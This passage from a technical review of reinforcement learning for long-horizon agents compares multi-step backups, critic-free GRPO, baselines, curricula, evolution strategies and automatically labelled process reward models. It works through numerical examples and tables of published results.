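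The penalties reuse estimates that training already needs, so updates took only 4.7% longer on average. When Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the agent's actions, the method matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level, despite the bias from lucky recordings.

### Gated backups

Xu and colleagues let the backup length vary from one recorded action to the next. Their method, HQL, extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of $N$ alternatives, which it samples from a model of the recorded behavior. Working backwards from the end of a recorded segment, it computes the target

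$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\big[\,Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big],$$

where the gate $c_{t+1}$ is 1 if the recorded action passes the test and 0 if it fails. The first two terms are the ordinary one-step target. The bracket is the amount by which later rewards and estimates exceed what the critic expected of the recorded action.

Suppose the reward is 0, there is no discount, and the best alternative has a value of 0.60. The critic gives the recorded action a value of 0.62, so the action passes the gate. If the target from the next step is 0.80, the correction is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, and the new target is 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78. If the best alternative had a value of 0.70, the gate would close and the target would be 0.70.

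Older corrections for multi-step returns also cut the backup at unlikely or inferior actions, but many of them need the probability of each action under both the recorded and the current policy. Modern generative policies may not provide those probabilities. HQL needs only sampled actions, but it depends on the critic to rank them correctly. If the critic overrates a poor recorded action, the backup continues and includes the bias from that action. The backup can also stop too early, when the critic overrates an alternative to a good recorded action.

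Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 30 simulated robot tasks, with the same number of critic targets per update and five runs each. Training used recorded data first and then new experience:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed backups of 8 steps, the best ordinary temporal-difference baseline | 49% |
| Action chunks of 8 steps | 45% |
| Inequality penalties | 62% |
| Gated backups (HQL) | 74% |
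| Gated backups with action chunks | 81% |

The gap between HQL and the ordinary baselines was largest on the longest tasks. On a three-cube task, HQL succeeded 54% of the time, while both multi-step baselines failed completely. Removing only the gate produced the weakest method on average.

On a second benchmark, with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, gated backups over chunks succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for fixed 100-step backups and 46% for fixed 200-step backups. These results come from a single run per task, but the 200-step version did worse than the 100-step version on seven of the eight tasks, as the bias term would suggest.

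A shorter horizon can explain only part of HQL's success. Although HQL could extend a target through 16 steps, 77% of the targets stopped after one, 17% after two, and none went beyond six. The average length was therefore at most about 1.5 steps, which under the formula would reduce the error from random residuals by less than a fifth. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method helps by choosing which targets to extend. Its sampling may also help, since HQL trains on consecutive steps and the one-step baseline uses separate ones. Abraham and colleagues found that training on consecutive steps sometimes improved one-step learning by itself.

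The gate is also less selective than it may appear. If the recorded action came from the same distribution as the four alternatives, it would rank first 20% of the time, close to the 23% of targets that HQL extended. Raising $N$ makes the test stricter and brings the method closer to one-step learning. Average success fell from 60% with four alternatives to 46% with 16, although Xu and colleagues also changed the number of actions the agent considered when acting.

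### When the critic is not the bottleneck

Even with a perfect critic, the policy network still has to learn which action is right. In a maze, that can depend on the layout of every corridor between the agent and a distant goal. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing two agents that only imitated recorded behavior and used no value estimates. The hierarchical one did much better on some tasks, including the eight cubes, and more accurate values can't explain that gain.

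Policy extraction, the step that turns value estimates into a policy, can also fail. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which poor extraction and poor generalization to new states limited offline learning, and they designed their own experiments to reduce both problems. Better critics still help when extraction works well. When Xu and colleagues replaced another method's critic with their own but kept that method's policy extraction, success on one three-cube task rose from 1% to 80%.

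A change that helps the critic can make the policy harder to learn. On navigation tasks, Song and colleagues' chunk-guided method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the one-step method it builds on and 8% for a method that used chunks throughout. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of learning chunked policies for walking robots, which need to react quickly. The poor policies made the chunk critic unreliable, and the penalty then passed the chunk critic's errors to the one-step critic.

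Results from Jeon and Lee show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives success rates on five tasks, with the maximum episode lengths that Xu and colleagues list:

| Task | Maximum steps | One-step | Multi-step | SHARSA | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 4,000 | 3% | 78% | 42% | 93% |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 5 | 1,000 | 19% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
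| Button puzzle, 4 by 6 | 1,000 | 13% | 53% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 1,000 | 20% | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |

With multi-step backups, the agent solved the longest task most of the time, but the backups barely helped on the cube tasks, which take far fewer steps. SHARSA did best on both cube tasks, although its critic did much worse than the recursive one in the maze. Jeon and Lee conclude that something other than horizon length makes the cube tasks hard, and they leave open when a hierarchy is worth using. The imitation results suggest that on these tasks subgoals matter at least as much for the policy as for the critic.

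## One reward at the end of a long episode

A developer who doesn't trust a critic can use GRPO, which computes one advantage from the final reward and applies it to every action. Value errors then can't build up, but the gradient becomes noisier as episodes get longer.

### How actions that don't matter add noise

Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. With a final reward $R$ and a baseline $b$, such as the group average, the gradient estimate from one episode is

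$$\hat g = (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t .$$

The same number, $R-b$, multiplies every term. Suppose a software agent can run either the full test suite or only the failing test, and the repair is equally likely to succeed either way. If the agent runs the full suite, training makes that choice more likely when the repair succeeds and less likely when it fails. These changes average to zero over many episodes, but in any single episode the change is pure noise.

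Suppose only one of 100 turns affects the outcome, and the terms $u_t$ are uncorrelated and similar in size. The expected gradient is the same as for a one-turn task, but the variance is about 100 times as large. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 10, and restoring it takes 100 times as many episodes. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this growth in noise to a random walk.

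Real agents may not follow this rule exactly, because their actions can be correlated and the baseline also matters. Zhang warns in his survey that the variance has no "universal horizon-only multiplier", but elsewhere in it he puts the ratio for 100 turns at roughly 100 times worse than for one. In his formula, the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, which implies a factor of 10.

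### When success becomes rare

Longer tasks are also harder to complete. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right completes 35% of 10-step tasks but only 1% of 44-step tasks. If the final reward requires every step to be right, most episodes receive no reward.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, calculate what this does to the gradient. Let $s$ be the probability of completing the whole task. If a change to the policy raises $s$ by a fixed proportion, the expected gradient is proportional to $s$. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is $s(1-s)$, or about $s$ when success is rare. With $N$ episodes, the squared expected gradient divided by the variance is therefore proportional to

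$$\frac{N s^2}{s} = N s .$$

In the example, the 44-step task needs about 36 times as many episodes as the 10-step task for an equally reliable update. Since $s$ shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, the required batch size grows exponentially.

Motwani and colleagues call $Ns$ the signal-to-noise ratio, but most of this literature uses that name for its square root. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, divide by the standard deviation instead of the variance. For $n$ subproblems that the policy solves with probability $p$ each, their ratio is proportional to $p^{n/2}$, the square root of the success rate $p^n$. The two results agree, although the ratio in Motwani and colleagues appears to fall twice as fast because it is squared.

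Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on synthetic math problems of adjustable length, rewarding only the final answer. After 400 million training tokens, its success rate rose from 13.4% to 68.4% on problems of length 8, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% at length 16 and from 5.6% to 9.1% at length 24. The initial success rates differ by a factor of only 2.4, so the formula would predict a much smaller difference in learning. One possible reason is that some of the initial successes on the longer problems were lucky guesses. The starting rate is the same at lengths 16 and 24, which suggests that guessing alone produces some minimum success rate. A lucky guess earns a reward for reasoning that didn't work, so it has much the same effect as a false positive.

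### False positives when success is rare

A verifier's false positives do far more damage when real successes are rare. The figures here are hypothetical arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose the agent completes a 44-step task 0.97% of the time, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Out of 10,000 episodes:

| True outcome | Episodes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
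| Success | 97 | 78 |
| Failure | 9,903 | 990 |

Only 7% of the rewards go to real successes. Raising that share to half would require a false positive rate below 0.8%.

The gap $J$ between the average rewards for success and failure is 0.70, so the average update is still in the right direction. On a task that the agent completes half the time, these error rates roughly double the number of episodes needed. Here they multiply that number by about 20, because false positives greatly increase the variance. False positives alone would multiply it by 12, and false negatives alone by only 1.25.

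GRPO can make this hard to notice. With a perfect verifier and eight attempts per task, 92% of the groups would contain no success and produce no gradient. With the noisy verifier, about 60% of the groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so there appears to be plenty to learn from, but in nine out of ten of those groups every rewarded attempt is a failure.

The calculation assumes that the false positives are random. Exploitable ones would do more harm, because triggering them is much easier than completing 44 steps correctly.

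### Decision density

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, argue that too much of the difficulty of learning from one final reward is attributed to episode length. They call a turn routine if the final reward has the same probability distribution whichever action the policy might take, and critical otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to change may be critical, while choosing how to display the file is probably routine. Decision density, $\rho$, is the expected share of critical turns.

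A perfect critic gives every action at a routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so routine turns add no noise. With one final reward they add noise in every episode. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns increase, the noise variance without a critic grows with the total number of turns, and with a perfect critic it stays level. The critic's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to

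$$\rho^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} .$$

If 4 of 64 turns are critical, this factor is 4. Pernot and Retault treat the law as an upper limit. A routine turn adds little noise when the policy nearly always takes the same action there, because $u_t$ is then small, and this happens more often late in training. Turns that matter slightly also reduce the critic's advantage, because even a perfect critic can't exclude them.

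They tested the law in Diluted Doors, a simulated tree of choices. At each critical turn only one door is correct, and between critical turns the agent takes up to 50 routine turns, in which its choices don't affect the reward. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. The critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times that of the method with one final reward when there were no routine turns, and 17.4 times when there were 50 for every critical turn.

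The critic helped much less in training. At the lowest density, the method without a critic took only 2.1 times as many training steps to reach the same reward, and with no routine turns, both methods took about as long. The first test used an exact critic at the start of training, while the second estimated values by running extra episodes from each state the agent visited. The training step counts exclude those extra episodes, so the critic may not have reduced total computation.

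Each extra routine turn in Diluted Doors both lowers the density and lengthens the episode, so this evidence doesn't show that density matters more than length. With a fixed number $C$ of critical turns, $\rho^{-1/2}$ equals $\sqrt{T/C}$, so the same measurements also fit a law based on length. Separating the two effects would require longer episodes at a constant density.

A simple example suggests that length matters even when every turn is critical. Suppose an agent makes $T$ independent yes-or-no choices at random, and each one changes the final score by $+1/T$ or $-1/T$. One choice contributes $1/T$, while the others together add random variation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The signal-to-noise ratio for that choice is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.1 for 100 choices, even though the density of critical turns is 1. A perfect critic would help a great deal because it removes the variation from the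 other choices.

Pernot and Retault conclude that a critic is unlikely to be worth using at high density, even over long horizons. Their theorem doesn't cover this example because it holds the critical part of the task fixed while routine turns increase. Density is still a useful explanation of why a long agent task can be noisier than you would expect from its number of difficult decisions. But nobody has measured density in real language-model agents, and Pernot and Retault ran no tests on them.

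### What a baseline can do

Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, give an exact formula for the cost of a poor choice. If $b^*$ is the best baseline in state $s$, using $b$ instead adds a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2 \mid s\big]\,(b-b^*)^2 .$$

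The best baseline is usually close to the value of the state, $V(s)$. GRPO uses the group's average reward throughout the episode, which estimates the value of the first state only. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of answering a question, and a good web search raises the chance to 90% while a bad one lowers it to 10%. After either search, the group average is off by 0.4. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that this mismatch could become much larger as they allowed more turns. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same extra term for conversations, where the tenth turn may be a compromise in one dialogue and an apology in another.

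Jiang and colleagues add that in extreme cases the group average can be worse than no baseline. After the bad search, the group average adds an error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, while a baseline of zero would add only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. After the good search, the group average again adds 0.16, but a baseline of zero would add 0.81, so the group average is still better overall if both searches are equally common. It can become worse overall if failing episodes last longer or contain larger gradient terms, because bad states then count for more.

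The optimal token baseline of Li and colleagues accounts for differences in the size of the gradient terms. For answer $i$, let $W_t^{(i)}$ be the sum of the squared sizes of all its terms up to token $t$. With a single final reward $R^{(i)}$, the baseline at token $t$ is the weighted average

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)} R^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}} .$$

Suppose a successful answer has $W_t = 10$ and a failed one has $W_t = 30$. The ordinary average reward is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.25. Using the weighted average changes the advantage of the failed answer, which has the larger gradient terms, from −0.5 to −0.25 and reduces the weighted sum of squared advantages from 10 to 7.5.

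Computing each token's true gradient would be too expensive, so the method approximates its squared size from the model's output probabilities $\pi$:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2 ,$$

where $y_t$ is the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This requires no extra training pass. With 4 answers per prompt, the method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. At a given token position, though, the baseline is the same for every answer in the group, whatever state each has reached. It reduces noise without finding out which action mattered.

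### When a critic is worse than none

A learned critic can follow changes in value that the group average misses. If the critic supplies only the baseline, its errors add variance but no bias. In the search example, the group average has a mean squared error of 0.16. A critic that is typically off by 0.2 is a better baseline, with a mean squared error of 0.04, but one that is typically off by 0.5 is worse, with a mean squared error of 0.25.

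A developer can compare the critic with the group average without knowing the true values, by measuring how well each predicts final rewards on new episodes. The randomness of the outcome adds the same amount to both squared errors, so if the critic's error is larger, the critic is the worse baseline, at least when gradient terms are similar in size.

PPO relies on its critic more heavily, because later value estimates also enter the advantage. Pernot and Retault analyze random errors in these advantages. If the errors add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per turn, the critic's benefit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$. With the constants left out, the factors at a density of 0.04 would be:

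| Noise variance from the critic | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.98 |

Once $\sigma^2$ exceeds the density, critic noise limits the benefit more than density does. The critic still helps until its noise is much larger, and exactly when it starts to hurt depends on constants the formula omits. The formula also omits systematic errors, which push the policy in the wrong direction and can add up through bootstrapping.

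A critic is hard to train when success is rare, because few of its training examples have a positive outcome. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to fill in Sudoku puzzles one cell per turn and rewarded it only for a complete solution. PPO raised its success rate from 64% to 91% on puzzles with 5 empty cells. On puzzles with 15 empty cells, PPO lowered the rate from 10% to zero, while GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, raised it to 41%. The researchers attribute PPO's failure to a critic that never learned useful values.

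Jiang and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which GRPO's reward suddenly collapses on long interactions while PPO stays stable but learns slowly at first. Both accounts can be true if PPO's critic needs enough early successes to start learning.

### Learning from successful episodes in hindsight

Another way to tell useful actions from useless ones is to compare successful episodes with all episodes. If successful agents opened the error log more often than agents did overall, opening it was probably a good action. But language agents rarely produce exactly the same action twice, so there are few repeated cases to count.

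Hindsight Policy Optimization, the method of Jiang and colleagues, groups actions by meaning:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each state and action into a vector, so that two phrasings of the same search query end up close together.
2. The algorithm collects the vectors from current episodes and, separately, those from successful episodes.
3. It finds a scoring function that is as high as possible on the successful set relative to the current one. The score may change only gradually between nearby vectors.
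4. Each step's score becomes an advantage for that step, which the algorithm combines with the usual advantage for the whole episode.

The limit on how quickly scores can change keeps the variance bounded, and Jiang and colleagues report less training noise and better performance on several long tasks. But the limit relies on similar actions having similar consequences, and two commands that delete files can differ by one character and have very different results.

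A high score also doesn't prove that an action caused the success. Zhang makes this point about related methods in which a language model reviews a finished episode. The model can't distinguish a good decision from a lucky one just by knowing the outcome. In the 44-step example, false positives would make up 93% of the episodes that the verifier marked as successful, so the agent would mostly learn from the comparison to imitate failed attempts.

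### Gradually longer tasks

Motwani and colleagues start with short episodes, where success is common, instead of reducing the noise in long ones. They build long problems by chaining school word problems from GSM8K, so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. Training starts with single problems and then moves to chains of two, three, four and five, with a reward only for the final answer.

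If the model has nearly mastered chains of length $k-1$, it usually reaches problem $k$ with the right number, so the reward mostly depends on that last problem. Motwani and colleagues prove that the batch size then has to grow only in proportion to the length of the full task. Their proof assumes that each position in the chain has its own parameters and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. It also requires problems that a developer can shorten.

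They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this curriculum and compared it with three alternatives that used the same amount of compute. The table gives accuracy by the number of problems in a chain:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Random mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
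| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum improved accuracy on chains of five by more than a fraction of a point. It also raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on GSM8K raised it to 6.9%.

The theory explains why training only on long chains failed, but not why the random mix did worse than no training. A fifth of that mix was single problems, which the model often solved. The order of training, or some instability in the mixed run, must therefore have an effect that the signal-to-noise calculation doesn't account for.

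The untrained model's scores also show that assuming independent errors is too optimistic. With 82.8% accuracy per problem, it would have solved 69% of the two-problem chains if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A real agent that is 90% reliable on isolated steps could therefore complete fewer 44-step tasks than the 1% expected with independent errors.

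A curriculum also protects against false positives. With the same noisy verifier, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 59% of five-step tasks, and 92% of the rewards would go to real successes.

### Changing the parameters instead of the actions

Evolution strategies avoid the sum over actions altogether. The method of Zheng and colleagues adds a random vector $\epsilon_i$ to the model's parameters, lets the altered model complete an episode, and records the reward. It repeats this with 32 different vectors and then moves the parameters towards the ones that did well. The contribution of one episode is roughly

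$$(R-b)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes. There is only one $\epsilon$ per episode, so this term doesn't grow with the number of turns.

The method is also noisy because a 4-billion-parameter model has a random vector with 4 billion entries, and one reward gives little information about which entries helped. If all 32 altered models fail, their rewards are identical and provide nothing to learn from, so the method doesn't solve the problem of rare success either.

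Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on the Sudoku task:

| Method | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

A different method led at each length, and evolution strategies led on the longest puzzles, as the variance argument predicts. But the evidence is thin, because each test set had only 32 puzzles, so the 12.5-point lead at 15 empty cells is a difference of 4 puzzles. With 10 empty cells, GRPO scored 44.8% under one set of sampling settings and 67.7% under the other, a larger difference than any between the best methods.

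The method also needs enough random vectors. In a simpler version with 8 vectors instead of 32, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 3.0% on the 15-cell puzzles, below where it had started. With 16 vectors, it reached 22.9%. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% with either 8 or 16. The method's clearest advantage is that it needs 8.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 58.9 for GRPO.

### Signs of trouble during training

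A sudden surge in the size of the gradient is one symptom of collapse. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, the competing methods improved for hundreds of steps before their gradients surged and their scores collapsed. The surge and the collapse came at about the same time, so a developer who monitors only the gradient's size may notice the problem too late to save the run. A developer can also track the variance of the gradient between episodes, which Li and colleagues identify as the trigger.

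Rare tokens can contribute to these surges. Jiang and colleagues note that after many rounds of tool output, a model more often produces meaningless or repetitive text, including tokens it had given a low probability. By Li and colleagues' approximation, when a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the squared gradient size is 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one. A few unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh thousands of likely ones. A surge can also come from a mismatch between the policy that generated the episodes and the one being trained, so it doesn't prove that the horizon is too long.

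Repetitive behavior is another symptom. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study of multi-turn training in which agents settled into repeating a few safe actions, which the paper calls the "echo trap". Because the finding comes from a single study, he treats it as evidence of one way training can fail. In the Sudoku experiment, agents trained with PPO or GRPO usually hit the 45-turn limit on puzzles that need only 15 turns, while those trained with evolution strategies finished in 15.4 turns on average. Logging the number of turns and the share of repeated actions reveals the repetition even while nearly every episode still earns zero reward.

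## Labelling the intermediate steps

Labelling each step shortens the gap between a decision and the feedback on it. If a 40-step proof goes wrong at step 12, accurate step labels let training penalize that step instead of all 40. A process reward model is a network that learns from such labels to score every step of a solution. Human labels are laborious and expensive to collect, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), so developers mostly generate step labels automatically. These automatic labels are much noisier than checks of a final answer.

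### Monte Carlo labels

To label a step, a model continues the solution from that step several times, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, while a soft label records the fraction that do.

If each continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-r)^N$. Take a correct step on a problem so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed. With eight continuations, all of them fail 66% of the time, and the step gets the label "wrong". Now take a wrong step that the model notices and repairs in 10% of continuations. It gets the label "right" 57% of the time. More continuations reduce the first error and increase the second:

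| Step | Success per continuation | Labeled right, 8 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hard problem | 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

Requiring two successes out of eight has the opposite effect, since only 6% of the correct steps and 19% of the wrong ones would pass. Soft labels don't solve the problem either. With enough continuations, they settle at 0.05 for the correct step and 0.10 for the wrong one, which ranks the wrong step higher. More continuations average out the random sampling error but don't remove this systematic error.

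The label depends on the model that continues the solution as well as on the step. A stronger model might succeed from the correct step half the time, and it might also recover from the wrong one more often. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that Monte Carlo labels measure a value, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, while a process reward model should judge whether the step itself is correct. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) adds that the estimate is biased if the continuing model differs from an optimal one.

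A value can still be useful. If the policy being trained is also the model that continues the solution, and its success rate falls from 40% before a step to 10% after it, the step's advantage is −0.30, which is what a policy gradient needs. A mistake that the policy always repairs barely lowers its success rate. But the estimate goes out of date as the policy changes, and it is a poor target for a model that must judge steps from many questions. Within one question, correct steps will usually lead to more successes than wrong ones. This order is most likely to reverse when comparing a correct step on a hard question with a wrong step on an easy one.

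### What denoising gained

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured the noise on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people marked the first wrong step. With eight continuations per step, the labels were wrong about where the first error was, or whether there was one, in 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the continuations and 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B did. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the model rarely solves. With the Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solves.

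SCAN therefore avoids questions that are too hard for the continuing model. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers each question 64 or 128 times, and its share of right answers is its self-confidence on that question. Questions with low self-confidence drop out.
2. Solutions with the right final answer count as correct throughout, without further checks.
3. For the other solutions, the model continues eight times from each step in turn, and stops at the first step from which every continuation fails.
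4. The two steps before that point get soft labels, divided by the self-confidence. If half of the continuations succeed on a question that the model solves 80% of the time, the label is $0.5/0.8 = 0.63$.

This lowered the noise to 29.4% with the Qwen model and 19.1% with the Llama model. Generating 197,000 training examples took 374.5 GPU-hours. Ding and colleagues estimate that their smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter labeler uses 6% of the inference compute that ordinary Monte Carlo labels require. The method's second step leaves some errors uncorrected, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step.

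ProcessBench measures how often a model finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one, then reports the harmonic mean of the two rates as an F1 score. The paper's headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, overstates the value of denoising because the 19.9 came from a math model that was only prompted to judge steps, not from a process reward model trained on noisy labels. A fairer test compared two models, each trained on 100,000 examples with help from the same larger model, QwQ-32B. F1 was 52.5 without denoising and 60.8 with it. When the two models picked the best of eight answers, denoising raised accuracy only from 69.0% to 70.3%.

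Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to remove the false successes that come from repaired mistakes. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. Across seven models used to generate continuations, ordinary Monte Carlo labels agreed with human labels 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. The corrected labels agreed 66.7% to 69.3% of the time, so about three in ten were still wrong.

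Their second stage trains a process reward model, replaces any label that differs strongly from the model's own score, and trains again. Like other methods that relabel data with a model's predictions, this can reinforce a mistake the model has already learned. Still, both stages helped:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when picking the best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
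| Repaired mistakes removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Repaired mistakes removed, then repeated relabeling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The results in the last column are less impressive beside two simple baselines. A single answer generated without random sampling was right 72.7% of the time, more often than answers selected by a reward model trained on the ordinary labels. A majority vote over the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time, almost the same as the best reward model.

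Another option is to leave the labels alone and choose which solutions to train on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 continuations for each of 3.17 million steps. Only 3.6% of the steps have the label "wrong". They rank solutions by

$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R,$$

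where $p$ is the share of steps labeled right and $R$ is the average success rate of those steps. Suppose 60% of the steps in a solution have the label "right". If continuations from those steps succeed half the time, the solution scores 0.145. If they succeed only once in 16 attempts, it scores 0.018, because its "right" labels are probably luck or repairs. A solution with no wrong steps can score at most 0.05, since it provides no contrast.

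One model reached an F1 of 65.5 when trained on the top 10% of solutions, compared with 65.1 on the full dataset and 62.9 on a random 10%. A second model needed 25% of the data to match its score on the full dataset. Selecting solutions therefore mostly saves computation. Li, Huang and colleagues also tested other ways of labelling the full dataset. Requiring at least two successes out of 16 lowered the first model's score to 64.3, requiring three lowered it to 63.0, and using soft labels lowered it to 61.5. They suggest that a strict threshold rejects correct steps on hard problems, as in the example with eight continuations.

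### Model judges and human labels

A language model can also read a solution and judge each step without continuing from it. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Monte Carlo and human labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The judge was a model with 72 billion parameters, and it labeled the same 860,000 solutions as the Monte Carlo method. The 264,000 human-labeled examples came from PRM800K, an existing dataset. The table shows results on GSM8K's school problems and the much harder Omni-MATH, with the average F1 over all four parts of ProcessBench:

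| Source of labels | GSM8K, errors found | GSM8K, correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH, errors found | Omni-MATH, correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The model trained on Monte Carlo labels found the most errors on easy problems. On hard ones, it rejected almost half of the correct solutions, as we would expect if continuations often fail after correct steps. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted nearly every correct solution but missed most of the errors. The model trained on human labels had the best average, even though it had less than a third as many examples, all from a single set of competition problems.

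SCAN's best model averages 59.1, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels, but its advantage comes from the easier problems. On a set of olympiad problems, it accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, while the other model accepted 87.3%.

Combining two automatic sources of labels helps because their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the first error, which were about 40% of the data. A model trained on these solutions found errors far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

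The ranking reversed when the reward models picked the best of eight answers. Monte Carlo labels led with 65.9%, followed by the judge with 65.3% and human labels with 64.9%. All three scored below a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test counts an answer as correct if the final result is right, even if the steps are flawed, and Monte Carlo labels predict final results. The differences are also small, so the test is weak evidence about the quality of step labels.

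### Step credit for agents

Monte Carlo labels are harder to obtain for an agent. A model can reread the text of its first 20 turns, but, as Zhang notes in his survey, this doesn't restore the environment. The agent may have edited files or put an item in a shopping cart, and a fair continuation would have to start with the files and cart in the same state. The labels also require much more computation. Eight continuations from every turn of a 64-turn episode would take about 16,000 turns, or 250 times as many as in the original episode.

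Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid extra episodes by looking for states that recur. Their method, GiGPO, starts a group of agents on the same task from the same state, as GRPO does. Agents often return to the same web page or room, and GiGPO compares what happened after each visit. If $R_{i,t}$ is the discounted return of agent $i$ from step $t$, the advantage of its action is

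$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{episode}} + \omega\,\frac{R_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}_s}{\mathrm{std}_s}.$$

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage. The mean and standard deviation are taken over all visits to the same state $s$, and $\omega$ weights the step credit. Feng and colleagues also consider a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

An online shop illustrates the method. One agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another clicks "next page" and fails. With a discount of 0.95, and success one step after the right choice and three steps after the wrong one, the returns are 0.95 for the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for "next page". This order is correct, but without the division the advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60, so the wrong item gets almost as much credit as the right one. As with Monte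 Carlo labels, a mistake gets too much credit when the agent later repairs it, and here only the discount separates the two choices.

The method also requires states to recur. *STAPO* (2026) matches structured observations exactly and free text by similarity. Similarity matching finds more matches but may group states that differ in an important detail. Even when two pages are identical, the states can differ, for example in what is already in the cart.

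### Rare actions that happen to succeed

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in GiGPO's comparisons in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*. Suppose a state is visited eight times. Action A is taken seven times and leads to success in six, while action B is taken once and succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the mean return is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. B's step advantage is +0.38, while A's average is −0.05 because its one failure gets −2.65. The update therefore favors B based on a single success.

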